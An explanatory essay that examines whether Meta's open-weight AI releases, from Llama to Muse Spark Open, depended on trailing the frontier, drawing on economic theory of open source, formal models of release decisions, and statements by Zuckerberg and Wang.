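# Whether Meta's open-weight commitment depended on trailing the frontier

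## Open weights, the frontier and the claim about Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began giving away its main large AI models in 2023 under the name Llama. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally kept their best models private and sold access to them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, argued that free release was good for Meta and for the world. Sceptics said that Meta gave its models away because they trailed those of its rivals, so it had little to lose. Meta closed its leading model in April 2026 and returned to some free releases in August, and the sceptics' explanation can now be checked against those decisions.

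### What a developer releases

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. To make each prediction, it puts the preceding text through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights, which start out random. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Anyone who has the final weights and the fairly short program that applies them has the model. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

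The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, run and modify, but may keep everything else private. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) divides a model into training data, code and weights, and observes that developers often call a release open when they have shared only the weights. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls. Customers use it through an app, or their software sends requests through a paid interface (an API), but they never receive a copy.

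Having a model's weights allows many uses that an API does not. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building. It can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on the hospital's own examples, to handle its paperwork better. Cost is another attraction. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek, whose Chinese maker releases its weights.

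Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. If a developer has trained a model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon, someone with the weights can train it to comply. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) lists this among the early warnings about open weights, along with the warning that nobody can fix a vulnerability centrally once other people have the model.

That second warning is why no developer can recall a release. Taking down the download page does not remove the copies people already have. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can correct it for every user at once, block an abusive account, or switch the model off. With open weights it can publish a corrected version, but people who want the flaw will keep the old one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that developers must therefore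 rely almost entirely on precautions taken before release. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a similar point in June 2026, in remarks that appear in Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026). He said that Meta has many ways to limit risks when a model sits inside one of its products, and that this becomes much harder with an open model.

Meta has usually called its releases "open source", but the label is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains a fixed definition of the term for software, under which a licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. The Llama 2 licence discriminated against large rivals through a little-noticed clause, reported by Fortune (2023), that locked out companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license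 is not Open Source* rejected the label on such grounds, and a year later its *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* rejected it for Llama 3 as well. Another objection concerns the training data. In *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler points out that outsiders do not know exactly what went into the open-weight models they download, whereas they can read the source code of open-source software.

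Meta's newer models have different licences. Muse Glimmer, a small model, is released under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. For Muse Spark Open, businesses with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement before selling access to it, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Both models can be called "open weights" without settling what counts as "open source".

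### Frontier, gap and lag

The frontier is the capability of the best models available on a given date, whoever made them. It advances as better models are released, so a model can fall behind it without changing. The gap is how far a model scores below the best model of the same date on a stated test or index. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

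An invented example shows why the two measures can diverge. In January the best closed model scores 60 points on an index and the best open-weight model scores 45, a gap of 15 points. In July an open-weight model reaches 60, so the lag is six months for that level. But the best closed model has reached 70 by then, so the gap is still 10 points.

*Beyond the Binary* recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek announced comparable models, OpenAI's closed and DeepSeek's open. Within months OpenAI and Anthropic had new closed models that performed much better than their predecessors, and shortly afterwards DeepSeek released an update that came close to matching them.

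The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on what the test measures. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on practical knowledge relevant to biological threats and found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* uses this result to show how far the gap had shrunk. The gap could still be large in another subject, such as programming. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes the overall gap in October 2026 as narrow and finds no visible sign that closed models were pulling away.

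A company can trail the best open-weight models as well as the closed frontier, so anyone who says Meta is behind needs to specify whom it is behind. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one. So for a time, American developers trailed Chinese developers in open weights, and Meta also trailed the closed leaders.

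### The claim that Meta opens when it is behind

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 for research use, and Llama 2 that July with a commercial licence. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". In July 2025 he wrote that Meta needed to be careful about what it opened. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read this as a possible sign of retreat. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Two days earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that Meta planned to open versions of its new models later. On 10 August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, explained that Meta had made it by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. In October Meta launched its most advanced model, Muse Wonder,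 as a closed model, and then released Muse Spark Open.

The claim that Meta opens its models because it is behind, here called the trailing explanation, is almost as old as Llama. Before Llama 2 came out, Analytics India Magazine wrote that Meta was generous only because Llama had not yet caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM, and predicted that Meta would close its models as they improved. The magazine's precedent was OpenAI, which had released GPT-2 and later kept GPT-4 to itself. OpenAI is an odd precedent for the trailing explanation, since by the magazine's own account GPT-2 was ahead of everyone else's models when OpenAI opened it.

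By July 2024 the idea was common enough for the news agency AFP to attribute it simply to doubters, without naming any. Its article in The Star, *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist*, reported their argument that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field by giving away a powerful model. GZERO Media traced the decision to early 2023, when ChatGPT was getting all the attention and Meta reportedly felt left behind. Fortune's November account of how Llama 2 came about (2024) presented the decision as more deliberate. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who ran its research laboratory, believed that outside developers would improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone, which could help a company that observers thought was lagging badly.

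These accounts share a premise but propose three different mechanisms, which could all operate at once. In the first, a trailing model is worth little as a secret, so a company loses little by giving it away. In the second, openness attracts help in catching up. AFP's doubters had the third in mind, in which a free model damages the leaders' business.

Siegler is the most persistent named proponent of the claim that Meta's open-weight commitment depended on trailing the frontier. In *Nah, Facebook That* (July 2024), Siegler wrote that Zuckerberg had more or less admitted this on stage with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Next Platform's *For Meta Platforms, An Open AI Policy Is The Best Policy* (2024) gives a fuller account of his remarks. Zuckerberg said that Meta had built its data centres and computing infrastructure later than other technology companies, that its designs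 gave it no competitive advantage by the time they existed, and that it might as well publish them. He was frankly attributing Meta's openness to trailing, but he was talking about server designs. About Llama, he said that the earlier experience had left Meta well disposed to openness, and that the model would hardly work as well without outside developers around it.

Siegler forecast in 2025 that Meta would keep its best models closed and open older and smaller ones, and he repeated the forecast in April 2026 in *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models*. In August 2026 he qualified it. He thought Meta would say little about openness if it were in the lead, or if OpenAI and Anthropic were still pulling far ahead. On that view, a company talks about openness when it is behind the leaders but within reach of them. The forecast has held up so far. This does not show that Meta's rank was the cause because,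 as Siegler himself says, Google and OpenAI follow the same practice, and they give safety as a reason.

LeCun held nearly the opposite view while he was at Meta. In November 2023 he said, as Verdict reported, that sharing models had no commercial downside and that those who do AI research in secret fall behind. If he was right, a leading company has as much reason as any other to release its models openly. He also argued, in remarks that Fortune (2024) quoted the next April, that language models would become basic infrastructure for everybody, and he did not mention Meta's rank in making that argument. After Meta shipped a closed Muse model, Addy Osmani, a software engineer outside the company, rejected the cynical reading. He called the choice defensible under competitive, safety and regulatory pressure, and did not think that Meta had abandoned a principle.

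Part of the disagreement comes from the word "behind", which can refer to three things. If it means Meta's present rank, Muse Spark fits the claim poorly, because Meta kept it closed even though Wang conceded in June 2026 that it was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models". If it means the rank Meta expects to reach, Muse Spark fits reasonably well, since Wang added that he expected the coming models to compete with the best in the world. If it means the rank of the particular model, the claim is that Meta opens models that are no longer its best. That reading fits the October 2026 releases and is close to a stated policy. TechCentral.ie reports Wang as saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

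Other explanations do not directly involve rank. Meta may open models as long as it does not earn money by selling access to them (the revenue explanation), or when it expects outside developers to build on them and make them a standard (the ecosystem explanation). Or it may withhold weights when a model becomes too dangerous to release (the risk explanation). Wang gave this explanation for Muse Spark, telling Bloomberg that the model had set off internal warnings about biological risk, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*. A better model is likely to rank higher, be easier to sell and be more dangerous, so several of these explanations predict the same outcome, a closed flagship.

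### Motive and argument

Meta's reasons for opening its models don't determine whether open release can be safe, or whether anyone can pay for it, when the open model is as good as the best closed one.

Meta's case for openness could be right even if Meta made it only because it was losing. People often assume otherwise, which is the genetic fallacy of judging a claim by where it came from. Meta's data-centre designs are a good counterexample. Zuckerberg says Meta published them because it was late and had no advantage to protect. Suppliers then organised themselves around the designs, which made equipment cheaper for everyone and, he says, saved Meta billions of dollars. That figure is his own and hard to check, but Meta's motive doesn't make it less likely that a shared standard lowers prices. Zuckerberg has never claimed much altruism for Llama either. He told an audience in 2024 that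 Meta was not opening it out of kindness. He also argues that open software is more secure because more people look for holes in it. Whether he is right depends on how many holes people find and how quickly anyone can close them.

The same rule applies to Meta's opponents. In 2026 Anthropic declined to sign an industry letter in favour of open weights, saying it worried about the security implications if frontier models were released openly. Siegler writes that many people thought Anthropic was guarding its market, while others thought it simply believed what it said. Its worry may be well founded in either case.

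Meta's motives matter to a start-up that builds its product on Meta's models. The start-up needs to know whether the next model will be open, and Meta's reasons for openness are a better guide to that than its essays. A company's statement that openness is safe is also weaker evidence if the company stands to gain from openness than if it stands to lose.

If Meta released weights only when its models trailed, then the years in which people downloaded Llama without a catastrophe are evidence about trailing models. That safety record may be real and still offer little guidance about a release at the frontier, where no closed model has already shown what the new capability does in public hands. Meta's past finances are a similarly limited guide. Siegler observed in 2024 that Meta was earning nothing directly from Llama, which a company can bear for a while when its other businesses are rich.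 Meta now expects capital expenditure of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025, according to Observer. Its willingness to give away Llama when it was spending less does not establish that it, or any other company, would give away a leading model at the new level of spending.

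## Economic theory: when a firm gains by giving its model away

A company can spend heavily on a product, give it away and still profit. Most of the reasons were familiar by 2002, when companies such as IBM and Netscape were giving away software. Economists have since extended the reasoning to language models. In this literature, a firm's rank matters mainly because it affects how much the firm could earn by keeping its model private, though other factors affect those earnings too.

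### Complements and laggards

Complements are products that people use together, like cars and petrol. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky therefore advises companies to make the complements of their products as cheap as they can. IBM did this when it published the technical details of its personal computer. Other manufacturers began making memory cards and printers for it, and these cheap add-ons helped sell the computer. Microsoft then did the same to IBM. It supplied the operating system but kept the right to license it to other firms, which copied IBM's computer and drove down the price. More people bought computers, each of which needed an operating system.

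Spolsky thought this explained why large companies were paying programmers to write free software. IBM, for example, was becoming a consulting firm, and consulting is a complement of business software. A similar argument would apply to Meta. An advertiser who can make a video for a few cents has more reason to buy space on Instagram to show it. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, with Meta, which may treat advanced AI as a tool for its other businesses.

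He also warned that software is hard to turn into a commodity, a good that buyers will take from any seller. People stayed with Microsoft Office even though a rival, StarOffice, was free, because switching took effort. A free model will push down the price of other models only if their customers can easily switch to it.

In *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2000) argued that a company gains by releasing software it owns if the release raises its profit on a complementary product by more than it would have earned from the software itself. They inferred that the temptation to do this is particularly strong for a company that is too small to compete in the market for that software, or that is "lagging behind the leader and about to become extinct in that segment". The quoted sentence is unchanged in the published version, *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002).

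This claim is close to the trailing explanation but weaker. Lagging matters here because a laggard can earn little from selling its software. A company that never meant to sell gives up just as little, even if its software is the best available. Meta said in its Llama years that selling access was not its business, so it could have had little to lose from giving its models away, whatever their rank. Lerner and Tirole were also describing a company about to leave a market, a worse position than third or fourth place in a growing one. Their remark is an inference, since they say their paper offers no new theory or large statistical sample, and the example they cite is the computer maker SGI.

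A firm that trails its rivals can lose little by releasing its technology and still gain nothing. Netscape published part of its browser's code in 1998, and in the first year outsiders made only about two dozen postings. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* attributes this mostly to the code, whose parts were so interdependent that newcomers could not easily work on one alone. But it also suggests that programmers distrusted the arrangement, since a company may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep everything public. Developers who build on a company's open weights have the same worry about whether its next model will be open.

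### The decision as an inequality

These arguments combine into a single test. A firm gains by releasing a model when

C + I + T + W > R + L

On the left, C is the extra profit on complementary products, I is the value of outsiders' improvements, T is the help in recruiting talent, and W is the gain from weakening rivals. On the right, R is the access revenue the firm gives up and L is the value of the lead it hands to competitors. Nobody outside a firm can observe all six, and the firm itself may be guessing at several, but there is some evidence on their size.

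Outsiders do improve open models, but the value of their work to the firm is hard to measure. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) tracked the GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers before and after the first Llama release in February 2023. Habibi compared them with about 4,800 people who worked on popular projects outside AI, and excluded Meta employees. The researchers' activity rose by an estimated 40 to 140 percent relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and the period. Because GPT-4 came out less than three weeks after Llama, he also ran the comparison on only the days before GPT-4's release, and found a smaller rise. He does not claim to have proved that Llama caused the increase. The measure also counts work on any project, so it doesn't show how much of the extra effort was useful to Meta.

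Lerner and Tirole observed that talented programmers like to work where outsiders can see what they have done, which helps a company recruit them but also makes them easier for competitors to hire away. They gave the example of Sun, which might benefit if free software weakened Microsoft. Because Microsoft's other competitors would also benefit without paying, Lerner and Tirole expected companies' spending on free software to remain limited.

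On the other side of the inequality, customers pay much more for some models than for others. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models and handles just under 1 percent of the market. Closed models accounted for an average of 80 percent of the text processed there, at about six times the price of open ones. Closed models are not always leading models, so this is only indirect evidence of what a lead is worth. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, described coding agents in early 2026 as the first very large market in which buyers would keep paying a substantial premium for better models.

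A firm that publishes its weights keeps some of this revenue. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* argues that customers pay for a service, and the weights are only part of it. They also want computing capacity, tools and a supplier who is accountable if something goes wrong. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud, as Xu, Wang and colleagues note in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025). R is therefore what the firm would earn with the model closed minus what it would earn with the model open.

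Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, to estimate the costs and benefits of openness. They found that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs. If that is right, most of what a developer gains by opening a model arrives later, so release will appeal less to a firm that needs revenue soon than to one that can wait.

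### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm gains 3 from releasing a model, whether the model trails the frontier or leads it. Selling access would earn the firm 1 if the model trails and 10 if it leads, and release would wipe out that revenue. Assume that handing over the lead costs the firm nothing else, so L is zero.

Suppose a firm gains 3 from opening a model, but loses any revenue it earns from selling access to that model. Suppose also that this revenue is 1 if the model trails the frontier and 10 if it leads. A firm that sells access then opens its trailing model and keeps its leading model closed. A firm that doesn't sell access has no such revenue to lose, so it opens both.

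A firm that sells access to its models opens a model that trails its rivals' and keeps a leading one closed. A firm with the same two models and nothing to sell opens both. If the second firm starts charging for access, it closes its leading model, although its rank has not changed, and leaves the trailing one open. In practice, a firm is likely to start charging at about the time it catches up, since that is when it has something worth charging for. An outsider could then easily mistake the effect of the sales for the effect of the rank.

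If L is above zero, a firm's rank can affect whether it opens a model even if it sells no access. Suppose such a firm would lose 5 if competitors built its leading model into their own apps. It keeps that model closed because opening it would gain only 3, but it still opens a trailing model because competitors have no use for it. The trailing explanation, rather than the revenue explanation, is correct in this case.

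The gain from release can also shrink if outside developers already have a better free model, because they may ignore the new one. If release might bring only 0.5 and selling access could earn 1, a seller would close even its trailing model. So a firm can be too far behind to benefit from release.

Meta kept Muse Spark closed while still trailing the leaders. The example's original numbers don't explain this choice, because under them a trailing firm opens its model whether or not it sells access. Perhaps the gains from release had shrunk, or access to a second-rank model was worth more than the example assumes. Meta may also have been considering the models it expected to build next, or the danger of releasing this one.

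### What the formal models add

The example fixes the payoffs in advance and lets the firm choose once. Habibi built a model in which the firm can choose again in each period and the quality of its product depends on what it chose. The firm owns a language model of quality q. The best free alternative has quality q_B, which is no higher. The firm also owns a share of all the software products that could use a language model. If it opens its model, other people's work helps to improve it:

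next period's quality = q + ψK(own) + φK(outside)

K is the computing power that the firm and the outsiders put into using the model, and ψ and φ are how much each unit improves it. If the firm keeps the model closed, the last term disappears. The firm then collects access fees from some outsiders, while those who prefer the free alternative improve that instead. A firm can open a closed model later, but opening is irreversible.

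Habibi shows, under mild assumptions, that if there is a quality at which opening and closing a model are worth the same to a firm, the firm opens any model below that threshold and closes any model above it. The threshold rises as free models improve, because a better free model reduces what the firm can charge for access. A firm may therefore later open a model that it once had good reason to sell, but it has to do so while the model is still at least as good as the free alternatives, because otherwise nobody would switch to it. These incentives would be enough to make Meta close its best models and open older ones, as Siegler forecast, even if it had no concern about safety.

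Whether a firm is "behind" here depends on its lead over the best free model, not its distance from the closed frontier. A firm could be well behind OpenAI and still keep its model closed if the free models were even worse. For Muse Spark, the relevant comparison would be with the Chinese open-weight models of April 2026.

Habibi tested the prediction on 86 models that had scores on MMLU, a broad benchmark marked out of 100. A 10-point larger lead over the best open model was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower probability of release. After controlling for the lead, he found no detectable relationship between a model's own score and its release. Risk could still explain this result, even though more capable models should be more dangerous, because a developer who worries only about what a release adds to the models already in circulation would also respond to the lead. The data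 predate 2025, exclude models without an MMLU score, and show only a correlation.

In the same data, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers were, which suggests that the kind of company matters. Habibi's economic model offers an explanation. A small firm has few products of its own that a better AI model would improve, so it prefers to sell access. A firm with many such products gains more from outside help. But if a firm owns nearly all the products that would benefit, its own work on the model far exceeds anything outsiders could add, so it again has less reason to open it. A participant in the interview study *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) likewise said that start-ups rarely open their models because the model is all they have, while big companies have other services to sell.

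The economic model also predicts that a firm's policy preferences change with the size of its lead. A firm with a small lead benefits when the community around free models becomes more productive, because it intends to open its own model and use the community's help. A firm with a large lead sells access to its model and would prefer a weaker community, so it may favour regulation that hampers free models. A company that pulls ahead could therefore change its position on open weights without having learned anything new about their safety.

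Habibi left competition between developers to later work. Xu and colleagues include it in their study of a developer and one customer, a company that adapts the developer's model for its own application. In the second period, a rival offers another model. Openness makes the original model easier to adapt, but it also helps the customer adapt the rival's. Meanwhile, the customer gains experience with the original model, which makes switching harder.

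If the customer learns little, keeping that customer would require the developer to give up too much revenue today. The developer instead opens its model fully, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the customer leave. If the customer learns more, the developer can keep the customer by restricting openness, which makes the rival's model harder to adopt. If the customer learns still more, that experience is enough to keep the customer, so the developer charges a low fee and becomes more open again, though never fully open. Openness therefore falls and then rises as the customer learns more.

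This result bears on the version of the trailing explanation that concerns Meta's expected rank, because the developer opens its model most when it expects to lose its customer later. But the basic quality of the two models is fixed, so the developer's weakness comes from how easily the customer can leave. "Openness" also includes documentation and tools as well as weights, and the developer charges a licence fee even when fully open, whereas someone who has downloaded freely licensed weights can run them without paying one. The result supports the idea that expectations matter, but it is a poor guide to when Meta would publish weights.

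### Four explanations and what they predict

Each explanation of Meta's conduct rests on a different part of the decision. The trailing explanation is that being behind keeps both R and L small. The revenue explanation concerns R alone. The ecosystem explanation depends mainly on the left side, since a model becomes a standard only if outside developers adopt it. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* notes that a firm that can guide standards can fit them to its own infrastructure, and that weights well short of the cutting edge may suit only limited uses. If so, a weak model would be a poor way to set a standard.

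The inequality leaves out danger, which can rule out a release however large the gains, according to the risk explanation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) draws on earlier work that measures an open model's risk against its substitutes, and asks whether attackers would obtain the same knowledge anyway and whether defenders could deploy a fix. By that standard, a model that would have been too dangerous to release first may be acceptable once similar models have been released.

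The three readings of the trailing explanation require different evidence. Testing present rank requires comparing Meta's best model with the best models available on the same date. Testing expected rank requires knowing what Meta's leaders believed about models they had not yet built. Testing the rank of the particular model requires only a comparison with Meta's own best. The table lists each explanation's prediction, assuming nothing else changes.

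| Explanation | When Meta is behind | When Meta is level with the frontier | When Meta begins to sell access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing: present rank | Opens its best model | Closes its best model | No change unless its rank changes |
| Trailing: expected rank | Opens if it expects to stay behind, closes if it expects to catch up | Closes if it expects to keep up, opens if it expects to fall back | No change unless its expectations change |
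| Trailing: rank of the particular model | Closes its best model, opens weaker ones | Closes its best model, opens weaker ones | No change |
| Revenue | Opens if it sells no access | Opens if it sells no access | Closes models that earn more from access than release would bring, and may open the rest |
| Ecosystem | Opens if it expects developers to adopt the model | Opens, with more reason, since a better model attracts more developers | No change while it expects adoption |
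| Risk | Opens models that it judges safe enough | Closes any model that it judges too dangerous, which is more likely at this level | No change |

The explanations differ most clearly in two situations. If Meta caught up with the leading labs while selling no access to its models, the present-rank explanation predicts that it would close its best model, while the revenue explanation predicts that it would release the weights. If Meta began selling access while still well behind, its rank would favour releasing the weights, but revenue would favour closing any model that earned enough. Closing a leading model and selling access to it would fit nearly every explanation, except the ecosystem explanation if Meta still expected developers to adopt the model.

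Two readings of the trailing explanation are hard to refute. The first, that Meta's decision depended on the rank it expected to hold, fits almost any closed release if one assumes that Meta was optimistic, so testing it requires evidence of what Meta expected before the decision. The second, that the decision depended on the particular model, gives the same answer in every column because a company could follow that policy at any rank. It also doesn't explain why a company would adopt the policy.

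### From predictions to reasons

Spolsky's account of Netscape shows why a firm's motive shouldn't be inferred too quickly from its strategy. In his Joel on Software essay, he first explains that Netscape gave away its browser to sell servers, a textbook complement. He then admits it is more likely that Netscape's managers did not understand the technology and went along with their programmers, whose plan happened to suit the company. He also says that Sun promoted the Java programming language out of hatred for Microsoft. This went against Sun's interests, because Sun sold computers and Java made it easier to run software on anyone's computer.

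The formal models do not settle the question, because they assume that developers choose what is profitable. Jamison and Yu infer that long-term gains must be important because short-term gains fall short of the costs. That follows if the developers judged correctly, but if some of them opened models out of conviction or by mistake, there may be no long-term gain. Xu and colleagues cite Meta's move from Llama to Muse Spark as a reason to treat openness as a strategic choice, but they do not test their model on it.

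Nobody has measured these six quantities for Meta, so it is easy to find values that make any of its decisions look rational, including two opposite decisions a year apart. The predictions in the table limit this freedom, because a release that contradicts one of them is evidence against the explanation behind it. A release that agrees with a prediction is weaker evidence, since Meta may have had another reason for it, or several executives may have supported it for different reasons. To learn which reasons counted, one needs to know what the executives believed and said when they decided.

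## What Meta said about open release, 2024 to 2026

Zuckerberg gave his fullest account of Meta's reasons for open release on 23 July 2024, in the letter "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", which he published with the Llama 3.1 models. In a passage that appears in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, he wrote that openness would benefit the public by giving more people access to AI, stopping a few companies from holding all the power, and helping society deploy the technology more safely. He also gave four business reasons, each of which depended on circumstances that could change.

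### Four reasons to give Llama away

Zuckerberg did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's technology. Apple decides which apps people can install on an iPhone, and *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* (Shibu, 2024) reported that he traced his support for open AI largely to Meta's experience building on that closed platform. He had made the complaint in more detail in April, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Podcast). He said he minded Apple taking some of Meta's money less than he minded Apple stopping Meta from launching features. He worried that a handful of companies with closed models would soon be able to dictate what everyone else could build.

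Independence from OpenAI and Google is a good reason for Meta to have its own model, but a private Llama would provide that just as well. Zuckerberg justified releasing Llama with an argument about standards. If only Meta used it, he wrote, nobody else would build tools or chips for it, and it would fare no better than the closed versions of the Unix operating system, which lost out to the free Linux. In the interview, he said Meta might eventually spend $100 billion or more on AI, so it would save billions if outsiders found a way to run models 10 percent more cheaply.

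Zuckerberg acknowledged in the letter that Llama could become a standard only if developers expected the next version to be competitive and open too. Of his four reasons, the goal of making Llama a standard gives Meta the strongest incentive to open its best models and keep doing so.

He also argued that AI was so competitive that opening any one model would not give rivals a large advantage. In terms of the inequality from the economic theory, he was claiming that L, the value of the lead that a firm hands to competitors, is small. L is small for a trailing firm and for a leader whose rivals are close behind, but not for a firm that has pulled well ahead of the others.

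Selling access to models was not Meta's main business, so releasing them cost it little revenue, whereas OpenAI would have been giving away its main product. Meta still wanted some of that revenue. Zuckerberg told Patel that the Llama licence had a limit for the largest companies because he wanted a share of the proceeds when cloud providers resold the model. He did not know how significant the money would be, and said it was not the main thing Meta was doing.

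Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that he expected Llama to become the most advanced family of models in the industry starting the following year. This forecast fits poorly with the trailing explanation. If Meta had planned to be open only while it trailed, it would have been strange to promise openness and predict leadership in the same document. The forecast is especially hard to reconcile with the version of the explanation based on expected rank, which predicts that a company will close its models when it expects to catch up.

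The forecast may have been partly salesmanship. Developers choosing a standard want to know it will keep up, so Zuckerberg had a reason to sound confident whatever he believed. The forecast also committed him to very little, because the models did not exist yet. Meta's 2025 models were then poorly received in Silicon Valley, according to The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026), so he never had to decide whether to give away a Llama that led the field.

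### The conditions he stated in April 2024

Three months before the letter, Zuckerberg had told Patel that he had not "committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would keep a model closed if there was "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

Patel asked Zuckerberg what kind of change he had in mind. Zuckerberg said it was hard to answer in the abstract, and that the question was which harmful behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate once they appeared. He compared this with social media, where Meta had sorted harms into 18 or 19 categories and built systems to detect them.

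Patel questioned the comparison because a social network can keep running its filters, while people who have a model's weights can fine-tune its safeguards away. He imagined a future model that could look at a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change. Zuckerberg agreed that some people would try to remove the safeguards and that this was an issue. But he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having much stronger AI than everyone else, and thought that widespread AI would help defenders keep up. When Patel asked whether this would work for biological weapons, Zuckerberg said he did not know that it would. He suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training as one possible precaution.

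Nobody outside Meta could have checked whether a model met this condition, because Zuckerberg named no capability that would rule out release and no test for one. Patel said he wished Meta would write such limits down in advance, as other labs had. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but said Meta was concentrating on more ordinary harms, such as fraud and violence. Meta adopted formal rules later. But Zuckerberg stated the condition two years before Meta withheld the weights of a flagship model, so he did not invent it to excuse that decision.

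Zuckerberg stated a commercial condition for open release in the same interview. Patel asked whether Meta would open a model that had cost $10 billion and was completely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied, adding that Meta would have to keep evaluating the question. He explained that Meta tends to open its infrastructure and keep its products private, so it has published its server designs but not the code for Instagram. If the model became "more of the product itself", he said, the decision to open it would be trickier because Meta would be turning its product into a commodity. He did not think this had happened yet.

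That answer is very close to the revenue explanation. It suggests that Meta would have closed a model that became its product even if it was not the best available.

Zuckerberg rejected the idea that openness was only a phase. He said many investors could not understand why Meta would give its models away and assumed it would later make them proprietary. He compared their view to how people thought of peace before the emperor Augustus, as a short rest between wars. So far, the investors' assumption has proved more accurate for Meta's best models.

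### The letter and the earnings call of July 2025

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a short letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, and wrote that it was now in sight. He mentioned open source once. He wrote that the world should share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but that it would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". Still, he wrote, building a free society required Meta to aim to empower people as much as possible.

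The warning therefore qualifies the statements in favour of wide access that come before and after it. Safety is the only reason he gave for the warning, and he did not say which models Meta might withhold.

The rest of the letter shows a larger change. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that people would gain power over AI by downloading and modifying it. In 2025 he proposed giving everyone a personal assistant through Meta's own products, especially its glasses. People can use such an assistant without having its weights, so Meta could close every model it makes and still say that it was sharing superintelligence broadly.

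Later that day, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked how Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and higher returns on its infrastructure. Zuckerberg said that it had not "particularly changed". He said Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed, and he expected it to keep producing leading open ones. He repeated the point about safety and added that some models were becoming too big for many other people to use, so Meta had to consider whether releasing one would be productive or "really just primarily helping competitors".

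He had expressed no worry about helping competitors in that morning's letter, and the remark is hard to reconcile with his 2024 claim that an open model gave away no great advantage. Perhaps the models had become too large for most outsiders to run. If only large companies can run a model, fewer outsiders will improve it, and rivals will get more of the benefit from its release. But Meta had already opened the largest Llama 3.1, which had 405 billion parameters, and size did not rule out an open model later either, since Muse Spark Open has about twice as many.

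On the same call, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was developing models that would "push the frontier in the next year or so". He therefore expected to reach the frontier when he became more cautious, as the expected-rank version of the trailing explanation predicts. But he had also expected to lead in July 2024, when he argued for openness. If his expectations about rank were much the same both times, they cannot explain why his language changed.

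Immediate revenue doesn't explain it well either. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said on the call that she did not expect generative AI to contribute meaningfully to revenue in 2025 or 2026. Zuckerberg said that Meta usually spends a few years building a product and its audience before focusing on making money from it. Future revenue could still explain it, if Meta was already protecting something it hoped to sell later.

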